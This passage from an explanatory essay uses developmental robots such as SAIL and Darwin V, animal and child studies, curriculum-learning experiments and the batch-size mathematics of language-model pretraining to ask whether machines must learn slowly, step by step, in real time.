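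Technology Review's *Teachable Robots* (2003) describes a lesson in which SAIL held a doll and turned it to see it from all sides. Weng pressed switches to tell the robot that the doll was called "Barbie" and was small. According to him, SAIL needed three or four practice runs with a new toy before it could say the toy's name through a voice synthesiser. It could also sort familiar toys into boxes by size.

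| Skill | Amount of teaching | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a corridor | 10 laps | Reliable except at five over-lit places | Weng and Hwang |
| Turning eyes and arm to an object | 3 passes through recorded lessons | Object reliably in the centre of view | Weng and Hwang |
| Obeying 15 spoken commands | 15–30 minutes with one trainer | About 90% correct | Weng and Zhang |
| Naming a new toy | 3 or 4 practice runs | Says the name aloud | Technology Review |

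By then Weng thought that SAIL's simple body was holding it back, and his group had built a second robot, called Dav. It weighed 242 kilograms and could move in 43 independent ways. It had hands, as well as lips and eyebrows for making faces. Technology Review described it in 2003 as "still a baby". In a tutorial the following year, Weng showed Dav using a range sensor to avoid collisions. Dav had a better body than SAIL but had not yet developed skills beyond SAIL's.

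### Robots that taught themselves

Gerald Edelman, N. Almassy and Olaf Sporns built Darwin V, the other robot that encouraged Weng and colleagues in 2000, at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. They wanted to study how a body's activity and surroundings shape the connections in a simulated nervous system. Sporns later co-wrote the white paper with six others.

Darwin V's world contained two types of cube. It could "taste" them, and its designers had wired it to find some tastes attractive and others unpleasant. By moving around and tasting cubes, it learned to tell by sight which ones to choose. It also learned to recognise a cube wherever it appeared in the camera's view and whichever way it was turned. This shows that a machine can learn to recognise objects through its own actions, without anyone labelling pictures. But the designers had supplied its basic behaviours as well as its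 taste preferences, and a world with two types of cube is much simpler than a university corridor.

A group at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris wanted a robot that would choose its own lessons. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, in *The Playground Experiment*, gave it a form of curiosity based on learning progress. The robot constantly predicts what will happen next and keeps track of its errors in each kind of situation. Its reward is, roughly,

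learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now.

Suppose the robot is turning its head, and its error in predicting what it will see falls from 0.5 to 0.3. It earns a reward of 0.2. It earns nothing for looking at a blank wall, where the error was already close to zero, or at random flicker on a screen, where the error stays high. The robot therefore keeps turning its head until its predictions stop improving, then moves on to something else. If it sought out failed predictions instead, as SAIL's measure of novelty suggests, it might watch the flicker forever.

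*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes an experiment with such a robot on a baby's play mat, surrounded by objects it could learn to handle. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn and gradually moved to harder ones, avoiding those in which it could learn nothing, although nobody had programmed this sequence. A later review, *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* (Oudeyer, 2010), reports that robots of this kind came to distinguish their own bodies, physical objects and other agents by how much they could control each, and then developed simple imitation and communication building on these distinctions. *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) uses the same approach to examine whether children might discover communication just by exploring and playing.

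The Playground Experiment is better evidence for the order premise than SAIL's lessons, because no teacher chose the order, but it still supports only a weak version of the premise. A curious learner will start with easy things because it makes progress on them soonest, which doesn't show that it would have failed if it had started on harder ones. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, agree that later skills build on earlier ones. A child needs control of its gaze and head, and a steady trunk, before it can master reaching, for example. But they also cite evidence that infant development is messy, with sudden spurts and steps backwards, and that perception and movement develop at different rates.

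Lungarella and colleagues called the field "still in its infancy". Two of them, Giorgio Metta and Giulio Sandini, later played leading roles in its longest-running project, the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. A group of European laboratories began developing it in 2004 with EU money. Research groups in several countries acquired copies and used them to study skills such as reaching, crawling and learning words. The groups shared a robot design but mostly taught their robots separately, for their own experiments, so ten years of research on iCubs does not amount to ten years of experience for a single iCub.

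### Beside a two-year-old

An infant that is awake for an average of ten hours a day has about 7,300 hours of experience by its second birthday. SAIL's lessons in navigating corridors and following spoken commands took perhaps an hour and a half. Technology Review mentions "years" of training exercises, so the robot's total training time must be much higher. Even two hours every working day for five years would be only about 2,500 hours, or a third of the infant's total.

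In his tutorial, Weng used the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development. In the first, from birth to age two, a child learns to coordinate perception with movement. SAIL could do parts of this, such as turning its eyes and arm towards a toy. But most two-year-olds can also walk, climb, play with things they have never seen before and put words together to ask for what they want. SAIL could only link one trainer's commands to particular movements and a few names to particular toys.

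SAIL learned quickly in the lessons it had, but nobody would expect it to keep up that pace. At fifteen commands every half hour, it would know 219,000 after 7,300 hours. The commands would start to sound alike, and a robot with one arm can't do that many useful things. A child doesn't progress by adding separate responses at a steady rate, and a few thousand times as many lessons would probably not have given SAIL the abilities of a two-year-old.

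Weng and colleagues had hoped for a mental age of about six months, but Weng and Hwang reported steering errors, memory use and processing time rather than a mental age. The commercial forecast was little better. By 2015, well into the ten to twenty years that the white paper had allotted to professional customers, laboratories had bought iCubs, but there was no real market for robots that people had to raise. The household robots that sold in large numbers, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, came with software written for one job.

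SAIL also had competition in its best-known skill, navigation. In *Robots*, a rival forecast published in the same month as the white paper, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) wrote that research robots could already map their own routes and wander around office buildings all day. These robots did not have to be raised first. Weng and Hwang could reply that SAIL used only cameras, with no range sensor. But Moravec thought industrial customers would want robots to run for months without trouble, and a robot that sometimes went wrong near windows could not do that.

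### Why the robots stayed simple

Weng and Hwang wrote that a robot's abilities depend on its sensors, effectors, computing resources, developmental program and how people teach it. Any of these, or a lack of money, might explain why the robots remained so limited. The slow-development argument relies on one particular explanation, that real-time experience was too slow.

Weng and Hwang gave this some support when they wrote that SAIL would have to "live" longer before it could handle many more objects well. But its individual lessons were short, and it didn't seem to need more of the same ones. In the reaching task, its memory stopped growing once its actions matched the trainer's. Different lessons might have taken it further, and 7,300 hours of them would take one full-time teacher less than four years. A project could afford that with anything like the $70 million that Weng and colleagues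 requested. Learning in real time made a full robot infancy laborious, but the researchers never got far enough to find out whether the slow pace was the main obstacle.

Computing power was a more immediate limit. The images had only 1,200 pixels because the computer could handle so little in a tenth of a second. The four tasks of navigating, finding objects, turning the eyes and reaching used well under 400 of its 512 megabytes of memory, less than 1/250,000 of Weng and Hwang's figure for an adult brain. They expected enough disks to match a brain to cost $6,000 by 2008. Storage became much cheaper in the following years, but this did not produce a robot with adult abilities. More memory would have let SAIL store more examples but would not by itself have enabled it to plan.

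The weakness of the learning program therefore seems more important. Weng and Hwang ranked possible designs for a robot's mind in six types, each with more features than the last. They reported that the program that learned the corridors could not select what to attend to, rehearse an action before performing it or sense its own internal activity. More time in the corridor would not have supplied these abilities, because they were missing from the design. The white paper had said that a robot would reach higher mental ages without anyone rewriting its program, but Weng and Zhang designed a new version of SAIL's program, with two levels, before teaching it a new kind of learning, in which it combined movements.

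Hardware explains some failures, such as the mistakes near the windows. SAIL depended on research grants and company gifts, and more money would have bought better cameras and more teachers. But neither explains why the program lacked attention and rehearsal. It probably lacked them because the learning methods were too weak and the computers of the time were too slow to run much better ones. If so, we can learn little from these robots about how long a capable learner would need.

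### What raising a robot can prove

Oudeyer's review argues that building a working robot can show that a theory is coherent and that a mechanism is sufficient to produce some behaviour. It can also show that another mechanism is not necessary. In one experiment, a robot learned to predict how its camera image would change when it moved its arm, and acted to correct any mismatch. When a second robot moved its arm in front of the camera, the first one copied the movement. It had no representation of itself or of the other robot, so the fact that babies imitate people doesn't prove that they have one. Oudeyer notes that the experiment doesn't show that babies imitate in the same way as the robot.

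SAIL and the Playground robot show that a machine can learn some simple skills in stages and in real time. However many skills they learn, they cannot show that this upbringing is necessary, because another machine might learn the same skills from recordings or in a different order. A single machine that did so would show that the upbringing was unnecessary for those skills. Weng and Hwang wrote that SAIL could not learn the later steps of reaching effectively without the earlier ones, but they did not report trying to teach it the later steps alone.

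Such an attempt would have been much easier with robots than with children. Lungarella and colleagues pointed out that researchers can build any assumptions they like into a robot and test them without ethical problems. They can also keep everything else the same. Oudeyer describes an experiment with two groups of small wheeled robots that had identical control programs and differed only in where their two sensors were. Both groups avoided obstacles, but only the robots with sensors on their "cheeks" pushed the loose cubes in their arena into piles. Researchers could similarly have started two copies of SAIL from the same program, taught one in stages and the other all at once, and compared how well they learned to reach.

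## Experiments on whether learning must be active and step by step

Weng's group did not report such a comparison, but other researchers have made similar ones with animals and neural networks. Some showed two learners the same sights and let only one of them move. Others taught the same material in different orders. Nobody could ethically run such experiments on children, but illness and blindness deprive some children of experiences that the interaction premise treats as essential.

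### Kittens and wheelchairs

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on active learning in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put pairs of them in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while the apparatus carried the other around in the same way, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow step on one side and what looks like a steep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of being able to.

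Held's group found a similar pattern in human adults. Volunteers looked through a prism that shifted everything sideways and tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter moved it for them. People who walked around wearing prisms also adapted, while people in a wheelchair did not, even when they controlled the chair themselves. Those who controlled the chair were active in the ordinary sense, since they chose where to go and therefore what they saw. Held's group concluded that the feedback has to match the behaviour that is adapting, in this case walking.

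A frightened or listless kitten might fail the cliff test even if it could see depth. Hein and his colleagues therefore covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. Each kitten passed the test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. They also found that kittens that had been carried for a while were later slower to learn a simple visual reaction than kittens that had always walked. Being carried seems to have taught them something unhelpful, perhaps that moving their legs didn't affect what they saw.

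Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Several found that adults adapted to prisms equally well when someone else moved them, and some found that adults adapted without moving at all. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues tested the idea that the carried kittens had simply been bored. They kept some kittens from walking but let them watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side, but kittens that got as much light and had less reason to pay attention did not. If Walk's group is right, a kitten has to pay attention to its surroundings but doesn't have to walk through them. The kittens could still move their heads, though, so they were not entirely passive.

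The kitten in the basket saw the scene change as the other kitten walked, but it also had no access to the commands that moved the other kitten's legs. A recording for a machine can include the actions as well as the images. SAIL's recorded corridor lessons paired every image with the correct heading, and the program learned from them. Held and Hein compared a learner that had both images and matching actions with one that had only the images. They didn't test a learner that received a full record of another's images and actions, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that with a kitten.

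### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The ferret experiment that Weng and colleagues cited is about a different question. Mriganka Sur, who co-wrote their white paper, and his colleagues connected newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory pathway, then trained the animals to respond one way to light and another to sound. When a light appeared where only the new pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as though they saw it rather than heard it. They could also distinguish stripes of different widths, though less sharply than normal ferrets.

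The researchers destroyed the auditory cortex to check that the ferrets were using it to detect light. Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the ferrets then lost most of their ability to detect light through the new pathway but could still detect sound. Destroying the normal visual pathway had made little difference. Makin and Krakauer regard this as powerful evidence that the ferrets were using the rewired region to detect light.

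In the white paper, Weng and colleagues took the ferret result to suggest that the cortex organises itself according to whatever signals it receives. Makin and Krakauer reply that genes largely determine how the cortex is organised, and that learning can only fine-tune it. They argue that the visual and auditory areas have much the same circuitry to begin with, so a basic operation such as detecting a signal could work on either kind of input. Nobody knows whether the ferrets would have seen anything if the nerves had led to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

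This matters for the learning premise because it suggests that an animal's developmental program contains more than a general learning procedure. A robot that starts with less might need more experience than an infant, or more engineering. But the experiment doesn't support the interaction premise. If anything, since the cortex can learn from whatever signal arrives, there is reason to expect that it could learn from a recorded signal too.

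### Children who cannot walk, speak or see

Babies who can move around on their own do better on some tests of spatial thinking. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes a task in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young babies keep searching the first hiding place. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl or had used a baby walker made this mistake less often than babies of that age who had done neither. In another study, children who had started walking earlier used more words for place and direction at 32 months. These are correlations, and a baby who walks early may be ahead for other reasons.

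Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a better test of whether moving around is necessary. This hereditary disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Children with type 2 can usually sit, but they never crawl or walk. Rivière's laboratory compared toddlers with type 2 who had never driven a powered wheelchair with healthy toddlers of the same age.

| Task | Children with type 2 | Result compared with healthy children |
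|---|---|---|
| Finding an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned 180° | 12, aged 21–36 months | No difference |
| Finding an object after it has moved out of sight among three places | 14, aged 20–36 months | Better |
| Understanding and using words for spatial relations | 12, aged 24–37 months | Equal in understanding, better in use |

The children were particularly good at using "in front of" and "behind", which most children find difficult. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around on one's own is neither necessary nor sufficient for these skills. They suggest that the children may have learned spatial words because they needed them to get adults to move things. The children may also have watched more carefully, which would fit with what Walk found in kittens. The groups were small, and the authors warn that a brain that develops under unusual conditions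 may acquire the same ability in a different way.

Children with type 1 of the disease can move even less, and many cannot hold up their heads or speak. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (2021), Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues studied the records of 22 of them, aged 3 to 11. The examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, with an eyebrow if necessary. The children's median IQ on a test of visual patterns was 120, and the ten most severely affected did as well as the others. Thirteen also took a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average for their age.

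The clinic had seen 74 patients with type 1, and the 22 in the study were in stable health, had complete records and could already communicate yes and no. They probably did better than the whole group would have. The IQ score also came from only one kind of puzzle. Even so, these scores would be hard to explain if a child had to handle objects and move around to develop normal intelligence.

The results for speech are different. In *Expressive language and social communication abilities in children with spinal muscular atrophy*, Brusa, Buchignani and colleagues (2025) asked the parents of 15 children who had received new drug treatments for type 1 of the disease which of 396 common words their child could say. The median was four words among the seven children with the more severe form and 298 among the eight with the milder form. All 15 were over two, and the checklist is meant for children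 aged 8 to 18 months. But the disease weakens the muscles needed for speaking, so a child may know many words that it cannot say. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of studies that used this kind of checklist, reports that most children with cerebral palsy who cannot speak are slow to learn to understand new words. But cerebral palsy results from brain damage, so it is a poor test of the effects of immobility.

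Blind children show how far language can make up for missing experience. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 toddlers blind from birth with 72 sighted toddlers who had equally large vocabularies. The blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". They were also older, averaging 32 months compared with 24, because most had learned to talk late. The age gap is only a rough measure of the delay, since the sighted group came from a database that stops at 30 months.

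In the long run, most of the difference between how blind and sighted people understand words disappears. Campbell and colleagues cite research in which blind adults judged how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are, and gave almost the same answers as sighted adults. Blind people also associate blue with cold and red with hot, and researchers can predict these associations from the contexts in which people use the words. Much of what sighted people learn about colour by looking is evidently also available in language. *Language and communication development in preschool children with visual impairment* summarises a longitudinal study which found that visually impaired children acquire language in the same pattern as sighted children, but more slowly.

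None of these children was as passive as a learner who only watches recordings. A child who can move only an eyebrow can still choose where to look and answer questions, and adults respond to what the child does. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that a mind needs much physical action, but it doesn't show whether a mind needs people who respond to it.

### One child's recordings

A neural network can be completely passive. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one on video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore on and off from the age of 6 months to 25 months. They used 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of the child's waking hours, which contained about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by adults.

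The network turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that the numbers for a frame become similar to those for the words spoken at that moment, and different from those for words spoken at other times. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar numbers. No one labels which part of the picture is the ball.

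Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's world, and had it pick the matching one. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pictures of objects against a white background, which looked quite different from anything in the video, it was right only 35% of the time. Most of the words it learned were names of things people can see, and it did not learn to speak.

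This is the clearest evidence against the interaction premise as Weng and colleagues stated it. The network had no influence over what the camera recorded, yet it learned the meanings of some words. The child did influence the recording, by turning its head towards things that interested it, and its parents talked about what it was looking at. The network may have benefited from this. If so, some learner has to act, but a different one can learn from the result, which is all a machine needs to learn faster than real time.

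### Simple lessons first

Animal research gives some support to the premise that skills must be learned in order. In a progress report on his later research, Hein states that kittens cannot learn to guide a reaching paw by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight. This resembles the claim by Weng and colleagues that a robot has to learn to hold a pen before it can learn to write. But it doesn't show that a teacher has to arrange lessons in that order, since a kitten that is free to do everything at once may learn the skills in that order on its own.

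To test directly whether learning must go step by step, researchers can change the order of a neural network's training examples. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "The boys who chase the dog run", where the network has to remember "boys" to predict "run" rather than "runs". The network failed when he trained it on the full range of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

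The network also succeeded on the full range of sentences when Elman limited its memory instead. He first wiped the memory after every three or four words, so the network could learn only from short stretches, then lengthened the stretches as training went on. Elman called this "the importance of starting small". He suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language by restricting them to the simpler parts until they are ready for the complicated ones.

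Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm this. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999), they trained similar networks on similar languages, and the networks learned well from complex sentences. Starting with simple sentences didn't help and often did harm, especially when the researchers made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They thought Elman's network had probably failed because of technical choices, such as giving its connections extremely small starting values. So when a network fails to learn a skill taught in the wrong order, the cause may lie more in how the researcher set up the network than in the skill itself.

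Starting with easy examples does sometimes help. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues trained a network to classify drawings as triangles, ellipses or rectangles. It made fewer mistakes if it spent the first half of its training on the most regular shapes, such as circles and squares. They also trained a language model on sentences containing only the 5,000 most common words, then added rarer words in steps until the vocabulary reached 20,000. It ended up better than a model trained on all 20,000 from the start. They suggested that easy examples guide a network towards a good general solution, which harder examples then refine.

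Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings on standard image datasets. They started training with a small pool of examples and enlarged it by adding the easiest first, the hardest first, or a random selection. With enough training time, the order hardly mattered. Random additions worked as well as easy ones, so any small benefit came from starting with a small pool. Putting easy examples first helped when training time was short or many of the images had wrong labels. A curriculum thus saved time, which is almost the opposite of what the slow-development argument requires.

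Language researchers have tested more childlike curricula in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the category. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that many teams in the first round tried presenting the text in order of difficulty. This mostly failed, although a few attempts brought modest gains. The best entries improved the network's design instead.

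Text sorted by difficulty may not be much like a childhood. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, came closer by using 29 million words from conversations with real children. They trained some models on conversations in order of the children's ages, some in reverse order, and some in random order. The order of the conversations made little difference. Mixing up the sentences within a conversation did more damage, so models benefit from training on exchanges that run in their original order.

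These experiments tested how well models learned language and recognised pictures. In both tasks, a hard example teaches even a beginner something, because the training program compares the model's guess with the right answer and makes a small correction. Order may matter more when a learner has to find the right action by trial and error. A robot that cannot hold a pen will never form a letter by accident, so it would never receive a reward for good handwriting to learn from.

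### A sequence without a teacher

Networks learn some things before others even when the training data are in random order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) worked out why for a simple kind of network in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks*. McClelland had also co-written the white paper on developmental robots in 2000.

Suppose that a network learns which properties belong to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its training data contain several patterns. The broadest is the difference between animals and plants, which affects many properties at once, such as moving and having roots. The difference between a canary and a salmon affects fewer. If *s* is the strength of a pattern in the data, the time *t* that the network takes to learn it is roughly

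*t* ∝ 1/*s*.

A pattern four times as strong takes about a quarter of the time to learn. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, as young children tend to do. Each distinction appears rather suddenly, after a period in which the network seems to have learned nothing about it. This happens even though the program shows the items in no particular order. The exact mathematics applies only to networks without the non-linear steps that practical networks use, but Saxe and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of more realistic ones.

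Language models also tend to learn skills in a typical order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language Acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, from different random starting points. They tested each copy throughout training with 96 sets of questions on grammar and meaning, and compared the results with the speech of 54 children. The copies tended to acquire skills in the same order, which partly matched the children's. But even the skills they mastered last had begun to improve in the earliest steps of training. The models were learning all the skills in parallel, at different speeds, without having to finish one stage before starting the next.

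Skills could appear in such an order just because some are easier. Researchers have to block an earlier skill to find out whether a later one depends on it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Partway through training, parts of a language model start linking words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object, and the model's grammar improves soon afterwards. When Chen and colleagues changed the training to prevent these links from forming, the model's grammar did not improve in this way. But when they blocked the links only briefly at the start, the finished model was slightly better than normal, apparently because it had time to learn other useful things first.

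The premise that skills must be learned in order is therefore partly right, because some skills depend on others, in neural networks as well as in kittens. But the order can come from the structure of the data and the way the network learns, without a teacher arranging the lessons. The sequence can also take place within a single training run.

### How many words a child needs

Children do have one great advantage over these models, in that they learn from far fewer words. BabyLM's organisers estimate that a child hears 2 million to 7 million words a year, or at most about 100 million by age thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child heard.

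The gap is smaller for some abilities. The winner of the first BabyLM Challenge trained on only 100 million words of text, but did about as well on a grammar test as an older Llama model trained on 2 trillion tokens. However, it went through its text many times and learned far less about the world. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation generally scored higher. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through their text, which still exposes a model to up to a billion words.

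What children take in besides words probably doesn't fully explain how efficiently they learn language. Sight and movement surely help, but blind children learn to talk, and children with severe muscular disease learn grammar even though they can hardly move. The way adults talk to children doesn't seem to explain it either, since Feng, Goodman and Frank found that child-directed speech was no better than other text for training a model. They concluded that children probably have a much better way of learning. Some of this advantage may be genetic, as Makin and Krakauer's view of the cortex would suggest, and some may depend on having people respond to them. Experiments have not yet separated these possibilities.

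The speed of progress, however, depends less on the number of words than on how long it takes to get through them. Suppose a company trains a model on 11 trillion words in three months. The model needs over 100,000 times as many words as the child but processes them several million times faster, so it finishes in about a fiftieth of the child's thirteen years. At the same rate, it would get through the child's 100 million words in little more than a minute. If researchers discovered how to make models learn as efficiently as a child, training could become much faster still, unless the new method needed far more computation for each word.

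Poor data efficiency slows a machine down only when nobody has recorded the experience it needs. There is an enormous amount of text, but no comparable record of what a robot's fingers feel as it ties a shoelace. If a child needs ten hours of practice to learn this and a robot needs ten thousand times as much, a single robot would have to practise day and night for more than eleven years.

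## How pretraining fits an immense amount of experience into weeks

A machine learning from text avoids that kind of wait, because the text has already been written and a company can have thousands of processors work on different parts of it at once. Early in 2026 the American start-up Arcee AI released a language model called Trinity Large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the model learned from 17 trillion tokens, which is nearly 13 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 97,000 years to read that much, while Arcee's training run took 33 days.

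### One step of training

A network's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it does, and they start out random. The training program feeds the network a passage of text. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 1/4, 0.69 if it was 1/2, and zero if it was 1.

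The program then calculates the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The network can learn grammar and geography this way, without being taught either directly, because both help to predict some tokens.

Because the whole passage is available from the start, the network can train on all its positions at once. It predicts the 500th token from the 499 real tokens before it, regardless of what it predicted at those earlier positions. A robot learning to pour tea can't train this way, because it has to tip the pot before it can find out where the tea goes.

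Separate passages don't depend on each other either, which makes data parallelism possible. Engineers put the same weights on many processors and send each processor different passages. Every processor computes a gradient from its own share. The processors then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the average as

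*G* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_B) / *B*,

where *g*₁ is the gradient from the first example and *B* is the batch size, the number of examples in one step. Suppose that four passages give gradients of 0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 0 for a particular weight. The average is 0.2, so with a step size of 0.1 the program lowers the weight by 0.02. The second passage alone would have raised it.

This kind of sharing requires surprisingly little data transfer. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, an analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that each processor has to receive about two numbers per weight at every step. The figure is 1.5 with four processors and just under 2 with two thousand. The processors also hold identical networks, so they don't have to allow for differences between bodies, as a thousand robots would.

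The program repeats this cycle until the text runs out. Each step has to wait for the one before, because the next gradient depends on the weights that the last step produced. The length of the run is therefore

time = number of steps × time per step.

The amount of text doesn't appear in this equation. If engineers double both the number of passages in each step and the number of processors, each step takes about as long, so the model trains on twice as much text in about the same time.

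### Seventeen trillion tokens in 33 days

Arcee used batches of 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or 100.7 million tokens per step. After 4.9 trillion tokens, it raised the batch size to 16,384 sequences, or 134.2 million tokens. The run took about 48,700 steps before the increase and about 90,200 after it, roughly 139,000 in total.

Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days, so each step lasted about 20 seconds. In one of the later steps, the model took in about 100 million words, which is the BabyLM organisers' upper estimate of how many a child hears by age thirteen. If Arcee had updated the weights after every sequence, it would have needed about two billion steps. Even at a tenth of a second each, those steps would have taken six and a half years.

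Other open models had similar schedules. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long the Allen Institute for AI took to train a model with 32 billion weights, and *Apertus* (2025) gives an estimate for a Swiss model with 70 billion weights.

| Model | Tokens | Nonstop reading time for a person | Processors | Duration of the main training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 97,000 years | 2,048 | 33 days |
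| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 31,000 years | 512, then 1,024 | 44.5 days |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 86,000 years | 4,096 | About 90 days (estimate) |

Trinity Large learned from three times as much text as Olmo 3 in three-quarters of the time. Its training run used more processors, of a newer type, and the model uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Atkins thought the same run would have taken two or three months on the previous generation of chips. The Apertus run used about 6 million processor-hours, so a single processor would have needed nearly 700 years.

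These durations don't include all the work of making a model. In Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large, the network began to send too much of its work to a few of its parts, and it stopped improving. The team made six changes at once to fix this and had no time to find out which had worked. Ettinger and colleagues report taking 56 days to get from the start of training to a finished reasoning model, but they were mostly applying a recipe they had already developed. Money is also a constraint. The Decoder reports that Trinity Large cost about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. Even so, the learning itself took about a month, so monthly performance records like those Weng and colleagues had planned for their robots would have had only one entry for Trinity Large.

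The comparison with reading time understates a child's experience, because a child takes in far more than words. But models can also be pretrained on recorded sights and sounds. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) converted images and audio into tokens. Their models first learned to predict these tokens from pictures and recordings without captions, and then learned how they relate to language. Each processor handled 5,474 tokens a second, about the same as the 5,300 to 5,500 for text alone. The finished models could answer questions about pictures and speech, though specialised systems were still better at perception. So even if a general intelligence should have several senses, as Stinson argues, it doesn't have to learn in real time, at least for senses whose input people can record.

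### How many lessons can run side by side

A company can't finish a training run in one step, however many processors it has, because averaging more gradients eventually does little to make the average more accurate. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand voters is much more accurate than a poll of ten, but a poll of ten million is hardly better than a poll of one million.

McCandlish and colleagues derived how much a training step reduces the loss if the program uses the best step size:

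reduction = maximum reduction / (1 + *B*_noise / *B*).

The quantity *B*_noise measures how much the gradients from different examples disagree, relative to the size of their average. When the batch is much smaller than this, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When the batch is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing. Over a whole run, this gives two equations for the number of steps *S* and the amount of data *E* that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

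*S* = *S*_min (1 + *B*_crit / *B*)

*E* = *E*_min (1 + *B* / *B*_crit)

Here *S*_min is the smallest possible number of steps, *E*_min is the smallest possible amount of data, and the critical batch size *B*_crit is *E*_min divided by *S*_min. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

Suppose a model needs at least 50,000 steps and at least a trillion tokens, which makes its critical batch size 20 million tokens. Suppose also that the company adds processors in proportion to the batch size, so each step always takes five seconds.

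| Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 550,000 | 1.1 trillion | 32 days |
| 20 million | 100,000 | 2 trillion | 6 days |
| 200 million | 55,000 | 11 trillion | 3.2 days |
| 2 billion | 50,500 | 101 trillion | 2.9 days |

The first tenfold increase in processors saves 26 days, while the last saves about six hours and requires nine times as much text. This corrects the earlier calculation in which a thousand robots shortened a twenty-year upbringing to a week. That calculation assumed that learners can pool their experience without loss, which is nearly true well below the critical batch size and badly wrong far above it. However many learners take part, training still takes at least *S*_min steps, one after another. This gives the order premise some mathematical support, because a network can't make a later correction until it has made the earlier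 ones, although each step can take only seconds.

McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks, including recognising images, predicting text and playing computer games. The largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for an image collection to millions for the game Dota 2, and the theory predicted them to within about a factor of ten. The largest useful batch also grew as a model improved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain that a poor model differs from its data in obvious ways, so a few examples are enough to show how to correct it, while a good model's remaining errors are subtle and take more examples to detect.

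Later researchers have measured the critical batch size for language models directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues:

*B*_crit = 22.91 × *D*^0.47,

where *D* is the total number of training tokens. For a billion tokens the rule gives a critical batch of about 390,000 tokens, and for 152 billion it gives about 4.1 million. If engineers keep their batches at this level, a hundred times as much text needs only about eleven times as many successive steps.

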